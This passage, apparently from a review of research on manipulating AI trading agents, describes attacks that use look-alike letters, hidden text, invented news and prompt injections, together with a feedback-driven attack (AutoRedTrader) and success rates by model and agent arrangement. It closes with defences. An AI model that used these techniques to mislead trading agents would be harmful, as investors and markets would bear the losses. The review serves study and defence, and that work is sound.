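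| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% | 16.3% |
| 4o-mini-high | 94.4% | 35.7% | 80.7% | 16.1% |
| 4o-mini | 89.4% | 14.1% | 46.0% | 15.9% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% | 15.2% |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85.0% | 19.5% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% | 19.2% |

OpenAI's o3 recognised the foreign letters and read the names correctly, but o3 Pro, a more expensive version of the same model, matched fewer than half of the headlines. The three finance models earned the highest returns when not under attack, but were among the easiest to mislead. Rizvani and colleagues conclude that a firm has to give up some profit to gain robustness. That conclusion is less certain than the accuracy results, because the returns differ by a few points and each comes from a single backtest.

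The simulated losses for the nine other models are harder to trust. With look-alike letters, the share of days on which the attack affected each model's system equals, to one decimal place, the fall in that model's matching accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 44.5 points, for example, and the attack affected 44.5% of days. Separate backtests would be unlikely to produce this match for all nine models, so the researchers may have calculated one figure from the other. The hidden phrase barely changed the average sentiment from 4o-mini, yet the study reports effects on 76% of days.

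### Would the altered text reach the model?

Both attacks require the altered text to reach the trading system intact. Rizvani and colleagues checked four programs that developers use to copy text from web pages. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden text, newspaper3k removed some of it, and none of them converted look-alike letters to the letters they imitate. The trading platforms Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB did not clean the text adequately either. The researchers warned the platforms' maintainers in September 2025.

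A firm that buys its news from a vendor may be less exposed. The researchers altered the headlines in the backtest after the vendor, Refinitiv, had delivered them. They did not know whether vendors clean their text, and they thought manipulation inside a vendor was unlikely.

They also surveyed 27 finance professionals, about a third of those they invited, most of whom worked in asset management or at hedge funds. About 70% said that firms in their industry used AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading at least somewhat commonly. Sixteen said that data providers prepared the news, so the vendors' practices matter. Nine considered it very realistic, and fifteen somewhat realistic, that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade. The question did not mention invisible changes, so the answers are evidence of the danger of false news in general at least as much as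 of the danger of these two attacks.

### False news in plain words

Wang and Saxena compared prompt injection with information injection, which uses undisguised false news. They built their own trading agent, with about 130 lines of code around a single request to GPT-4o-mini. The agent receives its current holdings, the news, and a stock's prices and technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices and trading volume), and returns an order to buy, sell or hold. They tested 25 false news items and 20 prompt injections on 15 US stocks, ten times each.

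| What the attacker adds | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| An invented event, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| The same conclusion from several supposed sources | 61.6% |
| A few indicators, with a request to decide on those alone | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that sentiment has turned | 50.7% |
| Prompt injection that claims authority | 22.8% |
| Prompt injection that changes the instructions | 16.9% |
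| Prompt injection against the agent's trading rules | 8.9% |
| Prompt injection that misuses tools | 6.7% |

The averages are 62% for false news and 14% for prompt injection. The agent had no tools to misuse, and excluding the tool misuse row raises the prompt injection average to 16%. The averages also don't separate the two methods cleanly, because asking the agent to consider only certain indicators is itself an instruction.

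Any change in the order or the number of shares counted as a success, even if it did not help the attacker. In a second test with invented events, the agent changed its decision in 543 of 990 runs (55%) and took the action the attacker intended in 474 (48%). In another 60, bad news made it cancel a planned purchase but not sell. Counting every change therefore inflates the success rate slightly.

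The agent's design matters more. The agent could not check a story and was instructed to use news as evidence, so the attack was bound to succeed fairly often. Wang and Saxena argue that retail traders will use such agents because they are cheap and can act before the news loses its value. They may be right, but the test does not show how the commercial agents behave.

When the researchers ran the agent 150 times with no false news, its decision never changed, so random variation does not explain the results. They did not test a harmless headline in the same place, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell how much of the effect comes from adding any text at all.

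### Sources, urgency and the right company

Two items, each about 30 words long, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. One reported that the chief executive had been arrested overnight, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue.

The arrest story's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when Wang and Saxena removed the words that suggested a source, such as a mention of federal investigators. Removing the signs of urgency had the same effect. Across the items they reworded, describing a report as unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%.

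They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility more than to the claim itself. The evidence for the fall to zero is thin, because they tested each story on only one stock, with five repetitions. Some of the removed words also carried information. A story that mentions a trading halt reports a second event, which gives an agent some reason to take the story more seriously.

The agent's decisions depended on which company a story was about. Items written for one stock and applied unchanged to another succeeded only 7% of the time, and most of those successes were between companies in related businesses. One false item still changed every decision when the researchers added 240 ordinary headlines. Those headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the story, so this was an easier test than one that included a denial from the company.

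### What the agent was about to do

The result also depended on what the agent would have decided without the false news. Invented indicators worked 91% of the time when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would have bought. Real indicators already supported those purchases, and false ones could not easily outweigh them. Invented events worked 69% of the time when the agent would have held and 100% when it would have bought.

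On the test date, the agent planned to buy five of the stocks and hold the other ten, so these percentages also compare different companies. Success ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. The agent had planned to hold both, so its plan explains only part of the variation.

When the agent already owned a stock, the attacks never changed its decision, but this doesn't show that it resisted them, because it had planned to sell its shares anyway. Success also depended on the operator's settings. In a test on five stocks, attacks succeeded 70% of the time with an aggressive trading policy and 28% with a conservative one.

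An attacker who knew the agent's plans could choose a technique to suit them, but an outsider would have to guess the plans from public prices. The attacker also gains little from one success. When Wang and Saxena simulated trading in six stocks over two months, a single false story left a $10,000 account better off by an average of $30 for good news and $125 for bad news. The attacker chose the direction of the trades, but whether they lost money depended on the market. Repeated good news raised the average result by $1,309 because prices were rising, while repeated bad news lowered it by $309.

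### Larger models and groups of agents

Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest items on two more capable models, using five stocks.

| Model | Invented events | Vague sentiment | Invented indicators | Several sources | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o could compare invented indicators with the real ones it was given, but it had no data that contradicted an invented arrest. GPT-5 ignored the invented events for two of the stocks and often acted on them for the other three. It did worse than GPT-4o on invented indicators, so using a more capable model did not consistently protect the agent.

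In these tests, the false item carried a label marking it as adversarial, which no real attacker would include. When the researchers removed the label and put the item first in the news, the attack's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0% to 46%. The other three models in that comparison acted on 60% to 72% of the unlabelled items. An operator who tested a model only with labelled attacks could wrongly conclude that it was immune.

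Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared three such arrangements with the single agent, on eight stocks.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report to an aggregator, who reports to a trader | 9% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then a trader decides | 74% |

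In the debate, the analysts came to accept the false story, and the trader acted on their apparent consensus. With an aggregator, the trader received a cautious summary and usually did nothing. The false story still appeared in some agent's output in every run, so the protection came from the trader's final decision.

The 9% could mean that the aggregator is good at detecting false reports, or only that it rarely acts on reports at all. A trader who ignores every dramatic report from a single source will rarely fall for a false one, but will also miss the true ones. The undisturbed system traded only one of the eight stocks, and the researchers did not test it with genuine breaking news, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

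Sua and colleagues also found that using several agents reduced the losses. A single agent lost 5.2 to 6.2 points to the always-negative posts, compared with at most 4.4 points for three analysts with one coordinator and 2.4 points with two coordinators. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) tested four roles and four arrangements of agents against one attacker who plants web content and another who can change an agent's prompt. According to Wang and Saxena, it concluded that no arrangement is inherently robust. An arrangement that filters out a planted story may offer little protection if the attacker controls one of the filtering agents.

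### Attacking with and without feedback

Wang and Saxena wrote their items once and never adjusted them to the agent's answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, describe an attack that learns from its victim. It makes small changes to real news, such as altering a figure or a cause, and discards versions that differ too much from the original or that a detector recognises as false. It then compares the agent's decision with the one it makes on unaltered news. A type of change that has altered h decisions gets the weight

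weight = 1 + α × h

and the attack chooses types in proportion to their weights. With eight types and α = 1, a type that has worked three times has a weight of 4 while the untried ones have 1 each. The attack then chooses it 4 times in 11, up from 1 in 8 at the start.

On Bitcoin data, 69% of the news that the agent retrieved came from the attacker, and 26.67% of its decisions changed. Wang and Saxena achieved a much higher rate, 62%, without feedback. The difference does not show that feedback is useless, because AutoRedTrader had to stay close to real news while Wang and Saxena could invent an arrest, and the agents and markets also differed. A fair comparison would require running both methods against the same agent with the same limits on what the attacker may write.

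AutoRedTrader also needs access that someone who posts news does not have. It reads the agent's decisions and returns, and it changes the agent's instructions to make the agent overconfident or afraid of losses. *TradeTrap* (2025) goes further by disturbing four parts of the system: market information, strategy, account records and trade execution. Both are better suited to testing a firm's own agent than to estimating what an outsider could do.

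Retail agents could narrow this gap, because an attacker can open an account with the same broker, connect the same public model and test stories in private, much as a spammer uses a test mailbox. The copy would lack the victim's instructions and holdings, both of which affect the result. It would still help the attacker discard stories like the unsourced arrest report, which an attacker with no feedback might publish without knowing that it no longer worked.

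### Agents that react together

One false story could reach thousands of agents that use the same few models and news feeds. Human traders often disagree about a story, so some buy when others sell, but Wang and Saxena argue that similar agents would herd, all placing the same order at about the same time.

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a false story led an account with $10,000 of its own and $10,000 of borrowed money to trade about $16,000 of shares. If 10,000 such accounts reacted, their orders would total $160 million. If the accounts used a mixture of the four models they compared, whose decisions changed in 46% to 72% of cases, the total would be $74 million to $115 million. Orders of that size could move the share price of a thinly traded company a long way. Wang and Saxena estimate that someone who traded ahead of the orders might make about $10 per agent, or $100,000 in this example,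 but this would require money and a broker, and they did not test it.

They did not simulate a population of agents either, and their results suggest that agents would react differently to the same story depending on whether they plan to buy, plan to hold or already own the shares, and on how cautious or aggressive they are. The simulated orders were not executed until the next market opening, whereas a crash like the one in 2013 requires sales within minutes. *The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain reaction among forecasting models that starts with small manipulations of share prices and involves no text.

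### Cleaning the text

Input cleaning is the least demanding defence against disguised headlines. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a program that converts Cyrillic look-alikes back to Latin letters. It undid their attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline.

An attacker can switch to other characters, such as a vertical bar in place of the letter "l". A program that converted every bar back to "l" would damage genuine headlines that use one as a separator. Attackers can also hide text by giving it zero size or almost the same colour as the page. It is safer to compare the stored text with what a browser displays and set aside any headline where the two differ. The researchers recommend that vendors keep both versions, along with the source and time of each headline.

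When false news is written in plain words, a filter that examines only the text cannot distinguish a report of an invented arrest from a report of a real one, because both name a source and sound urgent. If the filter blocks more false stories, it also blocks more true ones. Wang and Saxena therefore propose judging defences by how many attacks still succeed when each defence blocks the same fixed share of genuine news.

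### Checking the source

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena's earlier review of 15 academic trading agents, found none that both verified where a story came from and compared it with other outlets' reports. An agent could wait for a regulatory filing before acting on news of a resignation or takeover, but it would then miss the first price movement after a true report, and catching that movement is often the reason for trading on news.

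Waiting for a second outlet is quicker but less reliable, because the sources have to be independent and outlets often repeat each other. The false tariff story of April 2025 appeared on CNBC and then on Reuters, so a system that required two respected sources would have accepted it. Counting posts is even less reliable, since invented agreement between several sources changed 62% of the agent's decisions.

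*TrustTrade* (2026) gives an agent credibility scores for the reports of several other agents and has it rely on the reports that agree. It also gives the agent fixed summaries of recent prices to compare with news stories. In tests on data from early 2024, this approach made decisions more consistent. Liu and colleagues also report that price history made their agent more resistant to false news. An agent can use prices to check a claim about the past, such as a rally that never happened, but they are little help in checking a report of an arrest that nobody has yet had time to trade on.

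### Limiting the trade

A position limit restricts how much money an agent can lose to the false stories that get through. Suppose an agent with $20,000 to spend may put no more than 10% of it into a trade based on unconfirmed news. A false story then leads to a purchase of $2,000 instead of $16,000, and a 5% fall in the price costs $100 instead of $800. If 10,000 agents follow the same rule, their combined order shrinks from $160 million to $20 million, so limits also reduce the danger from herding.

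Limiting the size of trades based on unconfirmed news reduces profits from true stories in the same proportion as losses from false ones, which is costly for a firm that profits by acting first. The firm can raise the limit as confirmation arrives. It should also limit its total position based on unconfirmed news, because an attacker could otherwise post ten small stories instead of one large one. Wang and Saxena recommend such limits but did not measure their effect.

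A limit on purchases would not have prevented the losses from look-alike letters, because a system that fails to match a headline to a company may never place the order. To counter that attack, the firm has to clean the text, or at least raise an alarm when a company that is normally in the news every day seems to have no headlines.
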